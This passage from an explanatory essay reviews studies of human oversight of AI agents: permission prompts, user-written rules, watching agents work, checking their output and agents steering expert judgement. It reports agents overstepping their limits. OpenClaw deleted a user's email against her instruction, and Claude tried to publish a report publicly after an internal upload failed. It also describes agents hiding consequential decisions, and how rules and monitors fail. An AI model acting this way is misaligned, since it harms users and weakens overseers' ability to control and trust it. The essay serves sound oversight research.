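| 5%, like testers after 50 or more prompts | 99.05% | 62% |
| 13.6%, like the average tester | 99.14% | 65% |
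| All | 100% | 100% |

Over 50 actions, an overseer who approves everything and one who performs like the average tester will each probably see nothing go wrong, so neither could tell from their own results which of the two they were.

The 1% figure is invented. If dangerous actions were rarer, overseers would learn even less from their results. Some harm also goes unnoticed. Among the reports in Zhong and colleagues' collection that included when users found out, users realised only later in about 10% and remained unaware in 8%.

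Counting outcomes also treats every action as equally important. A deleted customer database is a disaster even if the agent ran 990 tests without trouble. For an overseer mainly worried about such a loss, the share of dangerous actions they stop matters much more than the share of all actions that turn out well. By that measure, the average tester's real control was 13.6%, which is low but well above zero.

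### When approving almost everything is reasonable

A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If one action in 100 is dangerous, a perfect overseer will approve the other 99. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests from Codex, a higher share than Claude Code's users approved, yet refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent went too far. Only a test that includes actions known to be dangerous can distinguish a reviewer like that from a person who approves requests without reading them.

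Approving a prompt without reading it can also be sensible. Suppose reading a prompt takes 16 seconds, one command in 100 is dangerous, and reading would catch half of the dangerous ones. If the damage from a dangerous command takes ten minutes to repair, reading saves an average of three seconds per prompt (0.01 × 0.5 × 600), so it isn't worth the time. If the repair takes ten hours, reading saves an average of 180 seconds per prompt and is worthwhile.

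This reasoning may even excuse some of Anthropic's testers, who had nothing of their own to repair. It applies less well to people handling passwords or customers' data, because nobody can undo a leak. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers gives some idea of whether people make this distinction. Of those surveyed, 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. This was most common for access to the internet or connected tools (36%) and least common for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Risk therefore seems to matter, but 21% still often approved access to sensitive files without close review.

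Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that chance could explain. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and differences in how often and how long they had used agents didn't explain the gap.

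Wu and colleagues report this as a habit rather than a mistake, since familiar or low-risk actions may not need close review. Some of these developers may also rely on watching the agent's output and stepping in when needed, as 57% said they did in the same survey. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

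It is harder to say whether people who approve almost everything think they are in control. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% said they skimmed requests and 20.6% said they approved them by default, so many know they aren't reading carefully. These people may have little control and know it, in which case their sense of control is accurate.

In the same survey, however, 47.7% believed that they read permission requests carefully, and 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. Salerno and colleagues didn't plant a dangerous command to check these self-reports. By contrast, far fewer of the testers, 13.6%, blocked such a command. The testers may have been much less careful than the practitioners, who were using agents for their own work. If the testers weren't, many people who think they read prompts carefully would approve a dangerous one.

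People who know they skim may still not know how much they miss. They may expect to notice a really dangerous command, but among Anthropic's testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts, about 95% approved one.

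## Setting rules and preferences before the agent acts

An overseer who is tired of permission prompts can decide in advance what an agent may do. One rule covers many actions, but its effect is harder to see than that of clicking "deny". Someone might set a spending limit on Monday and have the agent book a hotel on Thursday, with nothing on the screen to show whether the limit affected the booking. Overseers can therefore easily misjudge what a setting does, or whether it has any effect.

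### Settings that do nothing

Social media users have the same difficulty, because they can't easily check whether asking for fewer posts of a certain kind worked. For *The illusion of control: Placebo effects of control settings*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) built an experimental news feed and used it in an interview study and an online study. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, people often held themselves responsible, both with real settings and with ones that behaved randomly. These results concern satisfaction, which isn't the same as felt control.

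The gain in satisfaction was about one point on a seven-point scale, according to *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Vaccaro co-authored. The follow-up also measured felt control. In its main experiment, 762 US adults browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had no setting, and others had a seven-position slider that was supposed to filter the feed by popularity. Each position of the working slider showed posts with a certain range of likes. The placebo slider shuffled the posts into seven arbitrary groups and showed one group at each position, so moving it changed the feed but didn't filter it by popularity.

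This time, the settings made little difference to satisfaction. The largest gap between any two versions of the feed was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Only about three in ten people with a slider used it. Among those who did, the placebo raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and the working slider did no better. The data were barely compatible with no effect. People also chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't, although Hsu and colleagues adjusted for how far people generally believe they control events in their lives.

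The researchers suspect that the original effect was larger because the earlier feed showed only ten posts at a time. Even a random slider gave people something new to read, which is a real benefit.

A smaller follow-up with 123 Twitter users, who browsed their own feeds, again found little difference in satisfaction. But people who had a slider tended to report more control even if they never touched it. Hsu and colleagues think that by "I felt in control", people who left the slider alone may have meant that they could have changed the feed, while people who used it may have meant that they had changed it. An overseer could give the same ambiguous answer about an agent, because knowing where the settings page is may be enough to feel in control.

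Settings can also affect what people are willing to risk. Hsu and colleagues cite an experiment by Brandimarte and others in which people shared more information when they had finer control over how it would be shared. By the same logic, a traveller who has just filled in a page of permissions might give the agent access to a bank account they would otherwise not have connected.

### Supervising the same day in three ways

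Most settings on an agent do something, but they may do less than the overseer thinks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how much overreach people stopped and how much in control they felt. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and travel plans.

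The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Everyone saw the same plain descriptions, with no label to indicate which actions were overreach. Yan compared three designs:

- People allowed or denied every action.
- A model let eight of the actions run and asked people about the ten it was unsure of.
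- People wrote four standing rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Approved every action (34 people) | Asked when a model was unsure (44 people) | Wrote four rules (35 people) |
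|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Felt control | High | High | High |

People who wrote rules stopped the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less of it than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). The 14.5-point gap between the rules group and the model group was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

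The model stopped none of the seven overreach actions itself and passed them all to the participants. People in the first two groups therefore made the same seven decisions about overreach and blocked all of it by clicking "deny".

The rules spared each person about seven prompts, but writing them took roughly half a minute, so the total time was not reliably shorter than when people approved everything. The time saved should grow over weeks of use, since people write the rules once.

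### Why the rules blocked so little

The 35 participants set four rules each and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Sixteen participants chose it for all four. An "ask" rule postpones the person's decision until a permission prompt appears, and that prompt has the same problems of haste and fatigue as any other.

"Never" rules blocked 31 of the 245 overreach actions in this group (seven for each person), and "allow" rules let 15 run. The remaining 199 appeared as prompts, and people approved 133 of them. They approved each of the seven actions at a higher rate than the other two groups did.

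| Share of prompts approved | Approved every action | Asked when a model was unsure | Wrote four rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
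| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

This comparison is slightly unfair to the rules group. People who had chosen "never" didn't see a prompt, and they were probably the most cautious, so the people who did see one were more likely to approve. But this can't explain the whole difference, because even if everyone in the rules group who saw no prompt had refused, the group would have approved 54% of overreach actions, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action by hand.

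Yan could not determine why the rules group approved more. People who had written rules may have felt they had already dealt with the risk. Or they may have seen a prompt they had asked for as a sign that the rules were working, which made the action that triggered it look safer. Neither explanation has direct evidence yet.

Choosing "ask" was often reasonable, because one category could include both actions people wanted and actions they didn't. Before the task, participants had judged two examples from each category. For spending, one was a small fee the assistant had to pay to finish a job, and the other was an optional extra nobody had requested. Someone who would allow the first and forbid the second couldn't express that in a single rule about spending. When people gave different answers to the two examples, they usually chose "ask".

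Outside the private-information category, participants wrote only six "never" rules. These rules blocked 11 overreach actions, but also 11 actions that the day's tasks required (calculated from Yan's counts). For example, a rule against all spending would stop the agent from buying a lounge pass, but also from paying for a ride to the airport.

Private information was different because both actions in that category were overreach. A "never" rule would have blocked both without stopping anything legitimate, yet only ten people chose it, while 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". They couldn't know beforehand that the assistant would have no good reason to read their messages. Even so, some of the hesitation seems to come from writing a rule at all. Across the four categories, there were 22 cases where a participant had answered "allow" or "never" to both examples, but they turned that answer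 into a rule in only 11 of them.

### Were they wrong to feel in control?

After the simulated day, participants rated their agreement that they felt in control on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings were high in all three groups and did not differ reliably. Yet people who approved everything by hand prevented an average of 4.2 of the seven overreach actions that would otherwise have gone ahead, while people who wrote rules prevented only 2.8.

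People in the rules group personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran, so they were mostly right to feel in control if they took that to mean the decision was theirs. Some may also have been glad of the travel insurance, even though they hadn't asked for it.

But people also approved things they had said they didn't want. In 56 cases, a participant in the rules group had answered "never" to an example of an overreach action before the task, and was then asked to approve that action because their rule was "ask". They approved it in 24 of those cases. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or approved without much thought. Across the whole day, what happened matched participants' earlier preferences no better in the rules group than in the group that relied on the model.

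The ratings are also weak evidence that the three groups felt equally in control. Yan asked only one question about control and did not test whether the groups' ratings were equivalent. With 34 to 44 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. Participants also answered before they saw the final list of actions that had run. The list gave them no new information, because the assistant had reported after each action whether it was completed or skipped, but seeing four or five unrequested actions together might have lowered some ratings.

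The day was scripted and lasted a few minutes, and participants had no real money or messages at stake. Assignment to the groups was not fully random either, because after assigning people at random, Yan recruited more for the rules group alone, which was much smaller than the others. Among the people assigned at random, the rules group still blocked 25 points less overreach than the group that approved everything, so the later recruits did not create the result.

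However, that first rules group had only 16 of the 94 people, when an even split would give about 31. If the study's software gave everyone the same chance of each design, a group this small is unlikely to be bad luck. Perhaps more people abandoned the version that made them write rules, in which case those who finished it may not be typical.

### Rules that allow more than they appear to

Yan's participants mostly avoided firm rules, but programmers who use Claude Code write a lot of them, many of which permit nearly anything. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that lets the agent run some commands in the shell, the program that runs typed commands, without asking them. Five per cent allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code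 it receives.

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. Either way, at least about half of the people with such a rule had allowed almost everything.

It can be hard to tell a narrow rule from a broad one. Suppose a programmer is tired of approving a short Python script that counts the words in a report, and so allows all commands that begin with "python". The agent can now also use Python to delete the folder of reports or upload it to a website. A second rule that requires approval for the shell's delete command won't prevent the deletion, because Python can delete files without that command. Both rules work as written, but the programmer probably meant to allow only the word count.

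These figures describe what the rules permit, but Anthropic did not ask users what they thought they had permitted. At least some users probably knew the risk and accepted it, since 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off altogether.

The same rule can also permit less than it appears to. In auto mode, where an automated check reviews the agent's actions, Claude Code ignores allow-rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode. Someone who relies on the file during auto mode will therefore think the agent has permissions that it doesn't have.

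Yan's categories avoid the programmer's problem by naming consequences, such as deleting or spending, instead of commands. A rule like "never delete anything" is easy to understand but harder to enforce, because software has to recognise which of an agent's tools can delete things. Yan built a prototype in which an AI model sorts tools by reading their names and descriptions, and then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked, and stopped 4% that it should have let through.

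Sending the model's least confident classifications to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. When Yan had the model classify ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave inconsistent answers about what five of them do. These problems didn't affect the 113 participants, whose actions Yan had sorted by hand, but they would affect anyone who relied on such a rule in a real product. Those users would have no easy way to find out which tools the rule had missed.

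Even a well-enforced rule covers only what its author thought of. Anthropic describes an incident inside the company in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it. A person writing rules beforehand might well have considered who could use the internal drive, but not what the agent would try if the drive was unavailable.

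### Instructions and enforced limits

Many people tell the agent what not to do instead of opening a settings page. Summer Yue tried to keep control of OpenClaw this way before it deleted her email. She asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026).

Yan cites the case as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit. An instruction is part of the text the AI model uses to choose its next action, along with the emails it has read and the steps it has already taken. It makes some actions much less likely but doesn't prevent them. Yue's instruction apparently dropped out when the session was compressed, and no other safeguard was left.

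A message telling the agent to stop is an instruction too, and Yue's attempts to stop it from her phone failed.

An enforced limit sits outside the model, in software that the agent's requests must pass through. Yan's prototype works this way:

1. The agent asks a service, such as an email provider, which tools it offers.
2. The prototype sits between the two. It reads the list and labels each tool by its consequences.
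3. When the agent tries to use a tool, the prototype looks up the user's rule for that consequence.
4. It then passes the request on, asks the user or blocks it.

The last two steps don't use the agent's working memory, so compressing the session can't remove the rule. A simpler version is to give the agent access that lets it read email but not delete it. Yue's agent could then have lost her instruction without doing any damage. But it also couldn't have deleted the emails she wanted gone, so she would have had to clear out the inbox herself. An enforced "ask" rule would have been closer to what she wanted, although its protection would have depended on how carefully she read each request.

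An overseer can find it hard to tell an instruction from an enforced limit, because an agent following an instruction behaves just like one that cannot break it, until the instruction fails. OpenClaw's good behavior on Yue's test inbox fit both equally well. To find out which she had, Yue would have had to try to make the agent delete something without permission, or check what its access allowed.

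Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that Yue later called the episode a "rookie mistake". Vaccaro's participants also tended to hold themselves responsible when a setting failed, though Yue had more reason to, having given the agent the power to delete her mail. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent apologized and promised that it wouldn't happen again. Unless someone also changed what the agent had access to, it could lose that promise, like any other text, and delete her mail again.

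## Watching an agent and checking its finished work

An overseer who doesn't rely on prompts or rules can watch the agent work or check the result afterwards. Watching leaves time to stop a mistake but can take as long as the task, while checking afterwards is usually quicker but may catch the mistake too late. Either way, the overseer often has to notice problems without any warning on the screen.

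People often don't watch an agent while it works. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked in the background. Another gave an agent a prompt, did something else and came back to see what it had built.

### Watching an agent use websites

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people to supervise Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites by clicking and typing. The test websites contained 16 kinds of "dark pattern", a design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing data, that manipulates people into choices they might not otherwise make. Each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on eight others.

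For the supervised tasks, participants watched a recording that showed Operator's written plan in one panel and its actions on the website in the other. They could pause the video, let it play to signal approval, or skip the task to signal disagreement. Using recordings spared participants long waits and kept the agent's behaviour the same for everyone. But participants couldn't correct the agent and let it continue, so the study tested watching and stopping an agent more than full live supervision.

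Participants avoided the dark pattern more often when supervising than when working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, and less often in two. In the other four, everyone avoided it in both conditions. Tang and colleagues count 14 improvements, which seems to include the four ties. These results compare a person working alone with a person and an agent together, so they don't show how much control the supervisors had. To measure that, one would need to compare the supervised agent with the same agent on its own.

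An earlier phase of the study allows a rough version of that comparison. Without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the dark patterns by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. In the 11 tasks it could handle alone, supervised runs avoided the dark pattern 91% to 100% of the time, so the supervisors probably added little. If the recorded runs went the same way as the earlier ones, the supervisors' decisions mattered most in the other five:

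| Dark pattern | Avoided it when working alone | Avoided it when supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected settings that assume consent | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |

Supervisors avoided four of these five dark patterns more often than people working alone did, perhaps because the agent's question made them look. They almost always examined an action when Operator asked them to confirm it. Even so, they avoided the five patterns only 54% of the time on average. The individual percentages each come from about 11 people, so they are very uncertain.

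Participants also lost nothing by stopping the agent. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and stopping counted as avoiding the dark pattern. A person who needed the order to go through would have more reason to let the agent carry on.

Watching the agent seems to have narrowed what people saw. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of the tasks they did alone. The difference is small, but the interviews suggest a possible reason for it. Several people looked only at the product the agent had selected or the tab it had opened. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the website and realised the bags might be too small.

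Eight participants described switching back and forth between the two panels, often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess the agent's reasons for a choice because the display showed what it was doing but not why. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product.

Tang and colleagues report that people felt less in control when supervising an agent. This finding comes from interviews rather than ratings, so we can't compare the size of the drop with how much control people actually lost. Participants were happy to let the agent fill in forms, but objected when it picked one of several reasonable products without asking. One wanted to see the top three and decide. Those who objected knew they had lost a choice they cared about.

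### Checking work that looks finished

A person who waits for the finished work no longer has to follow two panels at once, but faulty work can look just like good work. In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well 36 people with at least basic Python skills could tell them apart.

Each participant completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent that wrote its code directly into their file. The researchers controlled the agent's code, which was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible failure, which made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks. Participants had to pass the checks before handing in their work, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

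Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three aspects of oversight:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions and how confident they were that the solution met every requirement.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what people visibly do to look for problems, such as reading the code, running it with their own inputs or questioning the agent.
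- **Effective oversight** is whether they find and fix the defect.

Effective oversight is close to real control, because every silent defect would have gone through if the person had simply accepted the code. People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%), so by this measure they had a moderate amount of control. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different set of defects could have produced a very different average.

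The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so someone who delegates to agents every day may be no better at checking the agents' work than someone who has just started.

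Confidence was a poor guide to whether someone had found the silent defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where people missed it, they rated their confidence 4 or 5. In the first round of three tasks, confidence averaged 4.30 when people had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. People who generally called themselves thorough didn't check more than others. But when someone rated their thoroughness on a task higher than usual, they tended to have spent longer on it and run the code more often. Sixteen people fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other. On average, they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on the one they fixed.

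One reason may be that people can rate their thoroughness by recalling how long they spent and what they tried, but to rate their confidence they have to judge code they may not fully understand. The causation could also run the other way, since finding a defect may make people feel they must have been thorough.

### Where the checking broke down

Most people who missed a silent defect had not simply trusted the automatic checks. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did at least one further check. The 43 misses divide as follows:

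| What the participant did | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 cases, the person never tested anything specific to the task. The billing task shows why this matters. The agent had to add up a club member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily expose this. Testing a €50 charge with a €50 refund takes seconds once someone has thought of it, and it would expose the error because the balance should be zero but the faulty code would leave €50.

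Some participants left that thinking to the agent. One copied the task's instructions to it and asked it to handle unusual cases. Another had it write the tests, then ran them. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover, but otherwise the agent may overlook the same requirement in both its work and the tests. The Lisbon traveller could ask the agent whether the itinerary is right and get a reassuring answer, but comparing the arrival date with the conference programme would be a better check.

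How busy participants looked was a poor sign of how well they were checking. On tasks where they fixed the silent defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with about 43% where they missed it. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish successful checks from failed ones. Time was a better sign. Participants took 10.8 minutes for the defects they fixed and 5.8 for those they missed, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

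### Confidence in the result and felt control

Confidence in a result is different from felt control. Dissanayake and colleagues asked people whether the code met its requirements, but not how much they thought the outcome had depended on them. Someone could be sure the code is right because they think the agent is excellent, yet believe their own review changed nothing. Another person could rewrite half the code and feel fully in charge, but still doubt that it works.

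The experiment shows that people often couldn't tell whether their checking had worked, but it can't establish that they overestimated their control. If overseers feel in control partly because they believe they would have caught a serious mistake, then in those cases they probably feel more in control than they are. Testing this would require asking people about both their sense of control and their confidence in their checking after the same task.

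It is also hard to say exactly how overconfident the participants were. A rating of 4 out of 5 can't be compared directly with the 39% of silent defects they fixed, because it doesn't mean that a participant expected to be right 80% of the time. Not everyone tried their hardest, either. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if the work were serious.

### After a visible failure

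An obvious mistake might make people check more carefully. One interviewee remembered an AI citing an article that didn't exist, which they said "snapped me out of it". The experiment could test this because each round of three tasks contained one visible failure and one silent defect, and their order varied.

Overall, a visible failure made no detectable difference to how often people caught silent defects, which was about four in ten both before and after it. But the timing seemed to matter. People caught 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after the visible failure, and only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people more careful and that a single success can undo the effect, but they call the evidence suggestive because only six people had a correct task in between.

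Another reason for caution is that the catch rate fell to 9%, while people who hadn't yet seen a visible failure in that round caught 39% of the silent defects. If the extra care had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%. Perhaps a success straight after a failure is especially reassuring. It seems at least as likely that these six people did badly for some other reason. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but that doesn't rule out differences between the people.

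If the effect is real, it won't much help someone whose agent rarely fails visibly, because most of their checks will follow a success. People caught 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, after seeing their first-round results, up from 10 of 36 in the first round, but their confidence hardly changed.

### Decisions the agent doesn't report

Each silent defect broke a written requirement, so a careful person could find it by comparing the code with the task. Many of an agent's choices have no written requirement to check them against. Anthropic describes Claude Code users as deciding what to build while the agent decides how to build it, but the agent's decisions can also change what the user gets.

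*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of choices by an agent that can affect its results or what they mean. An agent analysing data might drop the incomplete records, so that its results describe a different population. An agent comparing AI models might have to decide how to score unanswered questions, and the choice could reverse the ranking. An agent that is supposed to count only exact matches as correct might accept answers with a similar meaning, which changes what the score measures.

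Some of these choices may be sensible, but an overseer who reads only the final result may not know that there was a choice. The evidence is often in the record of the agent's work, scattered among messages, commands and files. The agent's shortcut in the biology lab's fruit-fly task was also visible only in the steps it took.

Automatic tests may not help overseers check an agent's work. Sun and colleagues built a set of 500 small changes to software projects, each of which altered something the project's documentation described, and kept only changes that passed the existing tests. An overseer who took passing tests as proof that the agent had followed the documentation would have accepted all 500.

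The researchers then tested whether eight AI models could spot unreported decisions, using real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. One agent, for example, had cleaned up a session in a way that risked deleting data the user wanted to keep. The models received the record up to the objection and had to identify the decision that needed the user's attention. The best model earned only about half the available marks.

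Sun and colleagues tested AI monitors rather than people, and didn't measure how much control anyone felt or had. A human overseer would know their own wishes better than any monitor, but would probably read much less of the record. The sessions also came from users who eventually objected, so they couldn't include a decision that nobody ever noticed.

When an agent doesn't report a decision, the overseer has less real control, even if they check everything they receive. Suppose the travel agent leaves out every flight with a layover and offers the traveller the best three that remain. The traveller still has a real choice among the three and may feel in control of the booking, but they don't know that the agent ruled out a much cheaper flight through Madrid.

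### Adopting the agent's preferences

An agent can also influence a decision that it discusses openly. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that when experts use an agent, people usually assume the expert still makes the decisions that matter. The paper behind that post, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026), tested this assumption in a randomised trial.

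Fifty people with experience in causal inference, the statistics of working out what causes what, used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend expanding the programme or ending it. Along the way they made four decisions for which both options were defensible. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
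- which of two statistical methods to use for comparing farms
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme
- whether to weight farms by production or count them equally

For each decision and for the final recommendation, a secret coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option. It had instructions not to distort the data and to change its position if the evidence clearly pointed the other way, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report on the trial.

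Analysts chose the option the agent favoured in 86% of the four analytical decisions, where chance would give 50%. Some would have chosen it anyway, so 86% overstates the agent's influence. Suppose that in a share *f* of decisions the analyst went along with the agent, and that in the rest they kept to their own preference, which the coin would match half the time. Then:

*f* + (1 − *f*) / 2 = 0.86, so *f* = 0.72

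On this simple model, the coin settled 72% of the decisions and the analyst settled 28%. In half of that 28%, the agent happened to favour what the analyst wanted, so analysts visibly went against it in only 14% of all decisions. Analysts were also 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. This difference is a contingency (ΔP), with the agent's preference in place of a person's action.

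In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts probably had no opinion to defend. But Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they still switched in 60% of cases.

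Afterwards, the researchers asked the analysts whose recommendation it was, which measures their sense of control more closely than confidence in the result does. Just over half (52%) rated it as more their own than the agent's. They were partly right, since the coin flip for the recommendation itself had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. But in a further analysis, the agent's assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Many analysts seem to have drawn their own conclusion from an analysis that the coin flips had largely shaped.

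When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Those who didn't mention it hadn't necessarily forgotten where the arguments came from, since someone explaining why they measured yield per hectare will naturally give the reason, not who or what suggested it. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and nearly half didn't rate the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, so some who never mentioned the agent probably knew it had contributed. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether analysts were persuaded or just went along with the agent.

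The analysts couldn't know how arbitrary the advice was. Six guessed that the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected that a coin flip had determined the advice. Those who followed the agent every time were as sure of their recommendation as everyone else. They resemble the café customers who felt they had chosen the magician's card, except that these analysts could have chosen differently.

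Following the agent was also reasonable. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who used the agent could therefore produce sounder work while having less say in its conclusions. As KIberblick points out, a reviewer looking for errors wouldn't notice this loss of influence, because neither option was wrong.

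An ordinary agent probably steers people less than the one in this trial, which had instructions to promote one side. The analysts also knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. People who run a cooperative might have resisted the agent more when deciding whether large farms should count for more than small ones.

More expertise may not protect overseers from an agent's influence, though. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes research in which listing prices swayed estate agents' judgement as much as students', although the estate agents largely denied it. Recognising the influence may not protect overseers either. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI arguments tailored to the individual, participants noticed when an AI was using their personal circumstances to persuade them and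 acknowledged that it had affected them, but they still changed their rankings of the options. An overseer can therefore know that an agent is influencing them and still have less control over the decision than they would have had without that influence.

Outside the laboratory, nobody randomly varies the agent's preferences from one user to the next. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it any preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If analysts using the same agent compared their work, they would mostly find that they agreed, and could easily take this as confirmation of their own judgement.

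## How to measure felt control against real control

Herdağdelen and colleagues could tell how far an agent had steered its users because coin flips had set the agent's preferences. To test whether overseers feel more in control than they are, experimenters similarly need to design the study so that they know how much the outcome depended on the overseer and can compare that with how much control the overseer reports. Yan measured the share of overreaching actions that people blocked and asked them to rate how in control they felt on a seven-point scale, but the two measures have no common unit.

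### Asking people how much control they had

Ratings are easy to collect, but their wording matters. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, had 78 people press a key and hear a tone, and asked them after each block, "How confident do you feel that your key presses produced the tones?" The question mixes how sure people are with how much they caused. Someone certain they caused half of the tones has no obvious answer. Didion and colleagues came closer to measuring felt control by asking participants how much they felt they had caused a game character to move.

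A direct question for an overseer would be "How much did your decisions change what the agent did?" The invented questions below sound similar, but someone who knows they had little control could still score high on them.

| Question | What it mostly measures | Who might score high without feeling in control |
|---|---|---|
| How much do you trust the agent? | Trust | Someone who left everything to it |
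| How sure are you that the itinerary is right? | Confidence in the result | Someone who thinks the agent is excellent and their own review changed nothing |
| How responsible are you for any mistakes? | Responsibility | An employee whose employer holds them liable for purchases they never saw |
| How happy are you with the trip? | Satisfaction | A traveller whose agent arranged a good trip without asking |

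Researchers often measure felt control with a ready-made questionnaire, the Sense of Agency Scale. *The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) presents the questionnaire's 13 statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Some describe having agency ("I am in full control of what I do") and others describe lacking it ("My actions just happen without my intention"). The two kinds give separate scores. *Measuring general sense of agency* (Xu, Legaspi and colleagues, 2024) found the same two-part structure in an online survey of 8,237 people in Japan.

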